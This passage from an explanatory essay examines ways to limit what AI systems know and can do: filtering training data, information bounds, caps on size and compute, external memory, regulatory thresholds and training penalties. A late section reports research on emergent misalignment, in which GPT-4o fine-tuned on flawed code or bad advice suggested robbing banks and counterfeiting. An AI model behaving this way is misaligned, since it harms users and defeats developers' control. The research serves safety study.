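Intuitively, anyone who has the data could run the training and get the weights, so the weights cannot reveal more about the fact than the data do. The proof splits up what the data and weights reveal together in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;W|D) = I(X;W) + I(X;D|W).

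The term I(X;W|D) is zero because the weights add no information about X once the data is known. I(X;D|W) cannot be negative, so removing both terms leaves the inequality. The proof does not depend on how large or intelligent the model is, or on how it represents what it has learned.

The guarantee holds only if D contains everything that shaped the weights. This includes the tokenizer, the labels, the ratings people give to answers during later training, and text generated by other models, which can pass on those models' traits.

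A model in use also receives new information, U, from its users and tools. If Y is its output, the bound becomes

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;U|D).

The last term is what the new information adds for someone who already has the training data, which can be more than it reveals by itself. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message. If the key is in the training data and the encrypted message arrives in a prompt, neither alone reveals the message's contents, but a model with both can read it. A prompt that looks innocuous can therefore supply information that was missing from the training data.

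If the training data D have no connection with a fact X, I(X;D) is zero and a model cannot infer X, however capable it is. But I(X;D) is above zero whenever the remaining documents contain indirect evidence about X, and the inequality gives no method for finding that evidence. It gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn about X from the data, and a model may learn much less.

The bound also places no limit on what a system can compute. The axioms of arithmetic determine the truth of every theorem that follows from them. Given the axioms, such a theorem therefore has zero uncertainty in the information-theoretic sense, even if it surprises a mathematician. The bound then reduces to 0 ≤ 0, whether or not the system can find a proof.

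### Evidence scattered across documents

Experiments can test how much indirect evidence a model can use. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on documents that together implied a fact that no single document stated. In earlier experiments, models applied facts that their training data stated explicitly, such as that a particular chatbot replies in German.

In one task, the team gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on 25,225 statements about distances and directions between these cities and known ones. One exact distance would place a hidden city on a circle around a known city, a second would usually narrow the location to two points, and a third would identify which was correct. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out known cities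 within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one, so the model had to combine more evidence than three distances.

They then asked which city each label stood for. The model could not see the training documents or write out its reasoning, but it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden city, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

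The researchers used four other tasks:

- **Coins:** The model saw single flips of biased coins and had to learn how biased each coin was.
- **Functions:** The model saw inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions, such as x + 14. Afterwards it could write correct definitions for most of the simple ones and often work backwards from output to input, but it struggled with more complicated functions.
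- **Mixtures of functions:** Each example used one of two hidden functions, with no label to say which. The model identified the pair more often than chance would predict, but still did poorly.
- **Parity:** The model saw whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. It then gave the correct hidden values a probability of 80% on average.

To check that the model had not guessed common answers, the team usually compared its answer for one label with its answers for others. A model that gives "x + 14" for every function has not learned which function is which.

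The coins are the most worrying case for a developer who filters documents one at a time, because a filter that judged each flip separately would have had no reason to remove any of them. If a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8, and both are equally likely beforehand, a single flip gives only about 0.01 bits of information about which it is. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities the trained models assigned, the researchers could correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

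These conditions were still easy, because the training sets consisted almost entirely of relevant evidence, whereas clues in a real corpus are mixed with vast amounts of other text. The results also varied a lot with the wording of the questions. The researchers judged that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because it would take much more complex reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so this judgement is weak evidence about current models.

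### Larger models and written reasoning

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the general term "out-of-context reasoning" for a model reaching a conclusion through reasoning that does not appear in the text in front of it. One of his examples is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined two facts, her birth in 1989 and that year's winner, without writing either down. In the hidden cities case, some of the reasoning may instead have taken place during training, as the model found a compact way to represent thousands of distances.

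There is some evidence that larger models do this better. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave both models. On three of the tasks, it was no better at the training task, so the gain did not come simply from learning the examples more accurately. But OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, and the researchers said that isolating the effect of size would take more careful experiments.

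More recent research shows that size is unlikely to be the only factor. Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on symbolic data. As Evans summarises it, the models first memorised facts, then learned to combine them in familiar ways, and only later in unfamiliar ones. A test early in training could therefore miss an ability that appears later. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues taught models relations such as a < b and b < c, then tested them on a < c. The models' performance depended on the complexity of the task. Evans also calls recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on combining several facts a notable update on earlier work.

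Models draw false conclusions in the same way as true ones. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments on five language models, that models link concepts that appear together in training, whether or not one causes the other. This produces correct generalisations when the causal link is real and fabrications when it isn't. A person trying to recover a removed fact would therefore get some wrong answers too, but this offers only modest protection because they may be able to check the answers.

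Models can also infer facts about themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour that researchers were training them to display. Removing documents about a model's training therefore does not guarantee that the model will remain ignorant of it.

Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models reason in writing. When they put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, it did worse than after fine-tuning and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. However, they had chosen tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and having to answer immediately is a severe handicap on a problem that most people would solve with a map and compass. A model that can reason at length could recall the distances and work out the location step by step. This is probably the more powerful way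 to recover a missing fact, and it's easier to monitor, provided the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

### Knowledge that arrives in use

A model that cannot infer a fact may still be given it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about excluded biology well when given the relevant abstract. People may also provide information unintentionally. Drexler pointed out that in some fields, tasks carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. A request to design a bridge might specify wind speeds, soil conditions and traffic loads, which together narrow down where it will stand. He suggested that a system could start each task from the same saved copy so it would not accumulate such clues.

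The number of different inputs a system can receive through a channel limits how much the channel can reveal. A tool that answers only yes or no provides at most 1 bit per answer, but 20 answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. A search engine can return a withheld fact in a single sentence. A program that runs code often comes with information too, such as documentation and time-zone files that list hundreds of places. A system that can carry out experiments can obtain information that no document contains. Leaving the mass of the electron out of the training data achieves little if the system can measure it with instruments.

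A developer who relies on missing information therefore has to control and record more than the documents used in pre-training:

- **Everything that shapes the weights:** Include later training examples, human ratings, tokenizers and text from other models, and check the dates and origins of sources.
- **The remaining data as a whole:** Look for facts that many harmless documents imply together, as well as documents that state them.
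- **Every input in use:** Record prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and measurements, and limit how many queries the system can make.
- **Combinations of the two:** Test whether new inputs complete something that the training data left unfinished.

Even complete records of a system's training data cannot stop it from inferring what follows from what it already knows. Preventing such inferences requires limiting the system's ability to reason or the computation it can use.

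### Sorting facts before filtering

Before building a filter, a developer can sort the facts they want to exclude by asking two questions about each:

1. Does the knowledge the system will keep already settle the answer, given enough computation? If so, the fact is derivable.
2. If not, would the remaining data probably look different if the answer had been different? If so, the fact is indirectly inferable. If not, it is purely contingent, and the system can learn it only from a new source.

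Suppose a developer wants to keep a system from knowing the result of last Saturday's lottery, in which a machine drew six numbers from 49. The result can't be derived mathematically, and almost nothing else in the world depends on it. Once the developer has removed the published results and any stories that mention the winning numbers, the system has to guess among 13,983,816 combinations. Filtering works well here, but a single web search would reveal the result, as would the answers to 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

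Suppose a village holds its market on Thursdays. A system cannot work out the day by reasoning alone, but removing every page that states it may not be enough. A timetable might list extra buses on Thursdays, a school might warn parents about parking that day, and a café might open early. These details would probably be different if the market were on Tuesdays, so a system could infer the day from them. To test how much evidence remains, the developer can give the filtered documents to the strongest model available, let it reason at length, and ask it for the market day in this village and many others. If it is right much more often than one time in seven, the rate expected by chance, the filter needs to remove more. A failure is less conclusive, because a better model might succeed. The developer can also use a method Drexler proposed in 2019, training one network to extract the information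 from another's internal state. If the extraction fails, the information is probably absent, unless something has deliberately hidden it.

The 1,000th prime number, 7,919, is an example of a derivable fact. Even if a developer deleted every list of primes from the training data, a system that can count and divide could find the number by testing each candidate in turn. This takes fewer than 200,000 divisions, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

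## Limiting model size and computation

A system could work out the 1,000th prime number under any practical limit on computation. Other problems can't be solved in practice only because they take too much computation. For example, someone who has a message in both plain and encrypted form could in principle find the 128-bit encryption key by trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, but no computer could finish the search. Designing a pathogen or a cyberattack lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can say in advance how much computation it would take.

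Developers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token of input or output. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP.

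A cap on parameters limits how much a model can store. A cap on training computation limits the product of model size and the amount of training data, so a developer can still choose between a small model trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on less. A cap on the computation used to run a system limits how long it can work on a problem if the cap applies to each task, how fast it works if the cap applies to each second, and how many copies can run at once if the cap applies to a whole data centre.

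### How much the parameters can hold

If a model has P parameters and each stores b bits on average, its capacity is

C = P × b.

The number of bits of information stored per parameter, b, has a hard ceiling because the weights cannot hold more information than the file that contains them. If a developer saves each parameter as an 8-bit number, b cannot exceed 8. In practice, training falls far short of this ceiling, so researchers have to measure b by experiment.

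Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store per parameter. They used invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. A program picked these details at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information they contained. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so recording one takes about 16 bits. Recording all the details of one person takes about 48 bits, not counting the name. The researchers trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million biographies, calculated the fewest bits each model would need to store to reach the accuracy it showed, and divided by its number of parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each fact appeared 100 times. Compressing the trained parameters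 to 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models could memorise by training them on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a sequence predicts its tokens with high probability, so the model can be used to encode the sequence in fewer bits. The total number of bits saved rose with the amount of training data, then levelled off. The researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters as 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

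Both figures come from small networks, and neither is a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the second method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest network that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, and tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had.

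| Measurement | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8, depending on precision |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts about pairs of entities | 2.04 to 2.19 on the larger datasets |

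Basareh and colleagues' results are consistent with the formula, at about 2 bits per parameter when every parameter is counted. They report that capacity grows exponentially with a network's width, but they gave every entity its own row in a table of parameters, and this table grew with the number of facts until it made up 99% of the network. They also cite a proof that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. For a million random yes-or-no facts, that would be roughly 1,000 parameters, each holding about 1,000 bits, but a 16-bit number can hold only 16.

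A developer who wants to use size to keep out a body of dangerous facts can now do the sum. Suppose the facts amount to 10 MB of information and the model has a billion parameters at 2 bits each:

- capacity of the model: 10⁹ × 2 = 2 × 10⁹ bits, or 250 MB
- size of the dangerous facts: 10 MB, or 8 × 10⁷ bits
- number of times they would fit: 2 × 10⁹ ÷ (8 × 10⁷) = 25

The facts would fit 45 times at 3.6 bits per parameter and 10 times at 0.8 bits, so the disagreement over b hardly matters here. At 2 bits per parameter, the developer would have to keep the model below 40 million parameters, about a third of the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, to prevent the facts from fitting. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, though their figure for the textbooks is rough.

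A cap also has to specify which parameters it covers. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. How much information a model can store depends on its total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less information than an ordinary model with the same total, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. The computation needed to run a model depends on the number of parameters in use, so a model can store a lot of information and still need little computation to run.

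### Which facts get the space

The capacity formula estimates how much a model can store, but not which facts it stores. That depends strongly on how often they appear in the training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats a model's recall of facts as depending on both its size and how often a topic appears in that text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes the result as a cutoff: a model recalls only facts more common than a certain level, and this level is lower for larger models. Shrinking a model therefore removes obscure facts first. This may help a little, since some hazardous technical details are obscure, but the model also loses every harmless fact that is equally rare and keeps any dangerous one that is common.

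The cutoff also depends on how the developer presents the data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When the training data repeated each useful fact 100 times, the junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of every useful document, the reduction fell to a factor of 2. A web address at the top of a page could work the same way. A developer who adds such labels to improve a model's general knowledge may also help it memorize rare facts that a size limit was supposed to exclude.

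A small model can still acquire skills. Morris and colleagues found that when the training text held more information than a model could store, the model memorised less about individual passages and began to learn general patterns. Similarly, Basareh and colleagues found that a network needed less width to memorise the same number of facts when the facts followed rules, such as A always being a sibling of B if B is a sibling of A. A model too small to store a long list of measurements may therefore have ample room for a method that follows from a few principles.

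A size limit works best alongside the bounded tasks and resource penalties that Drexler recommended. It is poorly suited to a general assistant, because almost everything is relevant to the assistant's task.

### Moving abilities outside the network

A network with limited capacity benefits from not storing what it can get elsewhere. Drexler proposed exploiting this by giving a system an efficient external resource during training. He argued that "under appropriate optimization pressures" the system will not develop the same ability internally. For example, a system with a reliable calculator gains little by using parameters for long division. Its arithmetic then passes through a component that people can identify, test and monitor, even if the rest of the system is opaque. The proposal depends heavily on the optimization pressures. If parameters are plentiful, or the calculator is slow,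 the system may well learn to do arithmetic internally as well as to use the calculator.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried this with facts. Their system works as follows:

1. An annotating model goes through Wikipedia and marks specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth, as an entity, a relation and a value.
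2. The values go into a database, which ended up with 54.6 million entries.
3. The training text now contains a database query at each marked fact, followed by the answer. The new model reads the answer but gets no reward for predicting it.
4. In use, the model writes a query when it needs a fact, a program looks up the closest match, and the model continues from the result.

The model still learns ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that people have birthdays and mothers, in its parameters. With 382 million parameters, it wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were found to be accurate, compared with 14.0% for a model of the same size trained without the database. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reached 34.0%. On a test of completing short factual statements, the gain was much smaller, from 52.0% to 58.1%. General language understanding was about the same with and without the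 database.

These scores show that the model can use the database, but not how much it memorised anyway. The researchers ran a more informative test by deleting database entries on chosen subjects. Afterwards, the model's answers about those subjects were statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned them, and the deletion left the model's other knowledge intact. The model therefore seems to have stored little of this information in its weights, at least for the facts tested.

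However, the researchers achieved this mainly by removing the reward for memorising, rather than by relying on competition over scarce parameters. Their method therefore depends on the annotating model, much as filtering depends on a classifier. If the annotator overlooks a fact in one article, training rewards the network for learning it there. The network also still reads the masked answers, and Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text found that masking tokens in this way suppressed knowledge less than removing them.

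*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a network does with a resource when nobody stops it from memorising. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Peking University added a large table to a mixture-of-experts model. At certain layers, the last few tokens determine which entries the model retrieves, and the network then computes how much weight to give them. The researchers removed some experts so that the total number of parameters and the computation per token stayed the same. In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the best results came from giving the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token.

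In a 27-billion-parameter model, the table raised scores by 3.4 points on a broad knowledge test and by 5.0 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It also helped with programming and mathematics. The researchers examined the model's internals and found evidence that its early layers no longer had to reconstruct common names and phrases, which left more of its layers for reasoning.

This fits the first half of Drexler's argument, since the network stopped doing some work that the table could do. But the system as a whole did not become more limited, because training put the freed parameters to other uses. To constrain a system by giving it an external resource, a developer would also have to shrink the core by at least as much as the resource saves, and test the core with the resource disconnected.

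The two designs also give people very different amounts of insight. A person can read, correct or delete an entry in the database of Zhao and colleagues. The table that Cheng and colleagues built contains learned vectors, and several phrases can share an entry, so it is no easier to read than the network, even though it is separate. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters, stored in a computer's ordinary memory, slowed the model by less than 3%. A cap on running computation would therefore barely limit such a table, and a cap on parameters would have to include it.

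Drexler has since become more confident that knowledge will move out of the network. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on two years of essays, predicts a shift from "opaque parameter blobs" to explicit representations that people can update. So far, though, the most capable example of separable memory is not readable by people. If he is right, the size of the core will be a weaker guide to what the whole system knows, and access to the external store will matter more.

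### Why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep making models of a given size more capable. According to the "densing law", which researchers proposed based on published models, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a fixed cap on parameters would allow nearly 11 times as much capability after one year and about 116 times after two. But Li, who describes the law, also gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. That is a tenfold gain in three years, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would produce a gain of more than a thousandfold. Either the example is very conservative or the rate has not held for models of this kind.

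Unlike skills, factual recall does not seem to improve in newer models of the same size. Li wrote 1,400 questions, in seven levels of obscurity, on facts that a model could not derive, such as the year a little-known institution opened. Even someone who knows that it opened after 1500 needs about 9 more bits of information to pin down the year, which better reasoning cannot supply. Among 100 open-weight models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. The measured gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, compared with the 1.29 expected if factual recall had followed the densing law.

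This is a preprint by a single author at a company. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which tends to strengthen the link between capability and score. Still, the finding agrees with the capacity experiments, where better training could bring a network closer to its capacity but could not raise that capacity much. A cap on parameters probably remains mostly effective at limiting contingent knowledge but becomes steadily less effective at limiting skills, which matter more to a developer worried about what a system can do.

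Part of the gain in skill per parameter comes from training small models on much more text, which a cap on training computation would limit. Such caps also weaken over time because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of performance with less computation. Researchers disagree about how quickly this efficiency improves. If it improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows gᵗ times as much effective computation after t years. The table compares two rates for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

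| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computation after two years | After five years, if the rate holds | Cap needed after two years to keep the limit steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 243 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 36 times | 7,776 times | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

A regulator who assumed the lower rate when the higher one was correct would allow four times too much effective computation after two years and 32 times too much after five. The regulator could lower the cap on a schedule, but would have to keep measuring the rate, and every reduction would restrict models that were previously legal. A single yearly rate is also a simplification. Some improvements help only with certain tasks, and others work only in large training runs, so a low cap may delay those.

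### Longer reasoning and outside tools

A cap on training computation does not limit how much computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models often do better when they write more. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁷. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much computation as fifty million of the longer answers, so a user can use a thousand times more reasoning and stay far below a limit designed for training.

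Extra reasoning helps most with answers a model can work out but could not produce in one go, such as the steps of a design. Developers who want to limit this need to cap the computation a model uses while running across a whole task, because a cap on each answer fails if the system can save its progress and continue in the next one.

Limits on computation also need to cover the computation done by a system's tools. A model can use a few hundred tokens to write a ten-line program, which can then carry out billions of operations that aren't counted in the model's own total. Drexler suggested using external resources to limit what a network develops internally, but here an external resource greatly extends what the system can do.

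### Thresholds in law and proposed caps

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation, which a model using 100 billion parameters per token would reach after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not limit the size of the models that developers may build and sell. A developer can try to show that a particular model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it as posing such a risk.

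The best argument for this rule is that a developer can calculate the computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and that large runs need so many chips that they are hard to hide. The drawback is that computation is only loosely related to danger. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues mention as typical of recent practice, takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold, whatever the tokens contain. The threshold can still work as a trigger for inspection despite some errors of this kind, because the Commission can correct them case by case.

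A hard cap has to be set accurately, because it forbids anything above it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, to keep them from becoming too powerful or too fast. Developers would first have to measure and report their computation in a standard way. Governments would then enforce the caps by law and through security features built into AI chips, like those in modern phones. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

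A strength of the proposal is that it limits the computation used to run a system as well as to train it, so it covers the longer reasoning that a training threshold misses. But Aguirre attributes the danger to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, none of which computation measures directly. A cap could stop a large, narrow system for scientific work while allowing an efficient autonomous agent. He would add strict liability for systems that combine all three and regulate others according to their risk, with the cap as a backstop. Chips already in use are a harder problem, because a government cannot rely on security features they lack.

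The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has also proposed caps on training, as part of an international agreement led by the United States and China. The parties would track AI chips to verify compliance. They would also address rising efficiency directly by restricting research that would let developers do more with the permitted computation. If such restrictions worked, a fixed cap would remain effective for much longer. But they would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a better training algorithm can start as one person's idea and spread in a short message. Much of the same research also makes harmless systems cheaper, so restricting it would sacrifice those savings too.

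## Setting the training objective and its costs

A cap on a system's size has no effect below the limit. A developer can instead add a penalty for size to the training objective, so that each part of the network has to improve performance enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. Drexler relied on such penalties for one of his less intuitive claims, that optimising a system harder can make it safer.

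Drexler argued in 2019 that optimising a machine for one task constrains its whole structure. In his example, a competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Similarly, he expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. People who worry about AI often treat optimisation as a source of danger, because a system that searches harder for ways to reach a goal may find harmful ones. Drexler replied that this concern usually assumes an open-ended goal and weak limits on resources.

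Drexler required the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalize a system's resource use and its unintended effects on people. An objective such as "design a bridge for this site, within an hour, on these computers" is bounded. Events in another country or ten years later can't raise the score, so training does not reward a system for influencing them. It also does not reward a system for avoiding harm to them, which is why Drexler added the penalties.

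In general form, training minimises

J = L + λC,

where L is the task loss (how badly the system does its task), C is the cost and λ is the price per unit of cost. C might count parameters, computing time or side effects, and a developer who wants to charge for several of these can add a term for each. The prices need not match real economic costs, because the developer can choose them to shape the system. Drexler thought that a high price on computation could block harmful schemes that nobody had foreseen, since working out an elaborate scheme takes a lot of planning.

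### What a price removes

Suppose C counts parameters and λ is 10⁻¹⁰. A component with 10⁷ parameters then adds 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 0.001 to J, so keeping it lowers J only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.001.

| Reduction in task loss | Charge for the component | Effect on J of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.001 | rises by 0.0006 | Dropped |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | falls by 0.001 | Kept |

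This calculation does not depend on whether a component is narrow or general. A translator needs some knowledge of medicine, law and everyday life to resolve ambiguous sentences, and Drexler himself argued that broad knowledge of the world can improve translation. Training therefore keeps general abilities that help with the task, so a penalty, like a cap on size, may do little to narrow a general assistant.

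A penalty on parameters can also remove things the developer wanted to keep. The task loss is an average over many examples, so a component that lowers the loss by 4 on one example in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0004, and training removes it. That component might hold a dangerous skill that nobody asked for, or it might let the translator recognise a message about a medical emergency. Raising the penalty makes the problem worse. At 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per parameter, the penalty for the component is 0.003, so training would remove even the one that lowered the loss by 0.002. The developer can protect a rare ability by adding more examples that need it.

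The sum assumes an ideal optimiser that compares the network with and without each component. Real training adjusts weights in small steps, and the number of parameters does not change until some weights reach exactly zero, so a simple count gives training no direction to follow. Developers use smoother substitutes. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used one called the group lasso:

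R = Σ₉ √(Σᵢ θᵢ²),

where the inner sum runs over the weights θᵢ in one group, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron, and the outer sum runs over the groups. Training then minimises L + λR. This tends to push whole groups of weights towards zero together, after which the developer can delete the neurons.

### Skills that need broader training

Michaud and colleagues studied when it is possible to build a strong but narrow system. They first trained small networks on an artificial puzzle. Each input contained 64 ones and zeros, plus four control digits that determined which question to answer. For each of four simple questions, the network had to say whether the number of ones in a different set of four positions was odd or even. For a combined question, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. The network had to learn from examples which positions mattered.

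When the researchers trained 40 networks on the simple and combined questions together, 27 learned the combined one within two billion examples. When they trained on the combined question alone, none of the 40 did. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and a network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than guessing. The simple questions let a network learn the puzzle in parts and then combine the four answers.

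A developer who trains a system only on the task they want may therefore never get it to do that task. The alternative is to train broadly first and remove the extra abilities afterwards. Michaud and colleagues describe their puzzle as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad corpus of text. Nobody has established how many useful skills are like the combined question.

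To test removal, the team also trained networks on two unrelated combined skills, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first. Some of the second skill often came back after a little more training, because the two skills shared neurons, though the extent varied a lot between networks. But when the team trained a network for 10,000 steps on the first skill alone, with the group lasso penalty, before deleting neurons, they could delete more without losing that skill and could not recover the second at all. This directly supports Drexler's claim that bounding the task and penalizing resource use remove unrelated abilities, although only in very small networks.

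Their experiment on a real language model is less conclusive. They cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, to specialise in Python code. The penalty made the model easier to shrink, but deleting neurons without the penalty and then training the remaining network on Python was more efficient. After this extra training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons. The experiment shows how to make a small specialist model, but Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, so it does not establish whether such a model is safe.

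They think the answer depends on what general ability consists of. If a large model has learned many separate mechanisms for particular tasks, a developer should be able to transfer the useful ones to a specialist model. If its ability comes from a single algorithm, it may be very hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### When narrow training changes everything else

Training on a narrow task can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

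Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so the team inferred that broad misalignment is easy to specify in training, perhaps because the model already represents it in some form.

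The objective in these experiments was narrow, but it didn't penalize changes in the model's other behaviour, so it met only some of Drexler's conditions. Penalizing the size of parameter changes might not have helped. Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that a model can learn to give only the narrow kind of bad answer, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient, since it takes a smaller change to the parameters. Such a penalty would therefore favour a model that misbehaves everywhere over one that misbehaves only in code. Drexler's argument treats broad abilities as requiring extra resources, but in this case the broad behaviour required a smaller change than the narrow one.

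The general solution also seems hard to avoid by adjusting how training proceeds. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned overall.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening one, which they call a toxic persona, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some of the reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four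 open-weight models and traces them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, arguing that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, roughly halved the rate of misalignment on average, even though the content stayed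 the same. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such relationship between distance and harmfulness, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona explanation.

The two accounts may be compatible, since a persona feature could be one of the things that makes a model represent two questions similarly. The finding about distance is more immediately useful to developers, because they can use it to estimate, before training begins, how far a change will spread. The method uses the model's internal activity, but nobody has to interpret it. However, the scores are noisy, since they came from another language model whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of people.

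### Charging for change

A developer can add a charge for the model's distance from a reference model, usually the version they started with. The objective becomes

J = L + λD,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the new and old models give to the next token. Suppose the old model gives two possible words a probability of 0.5 each, and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

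D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

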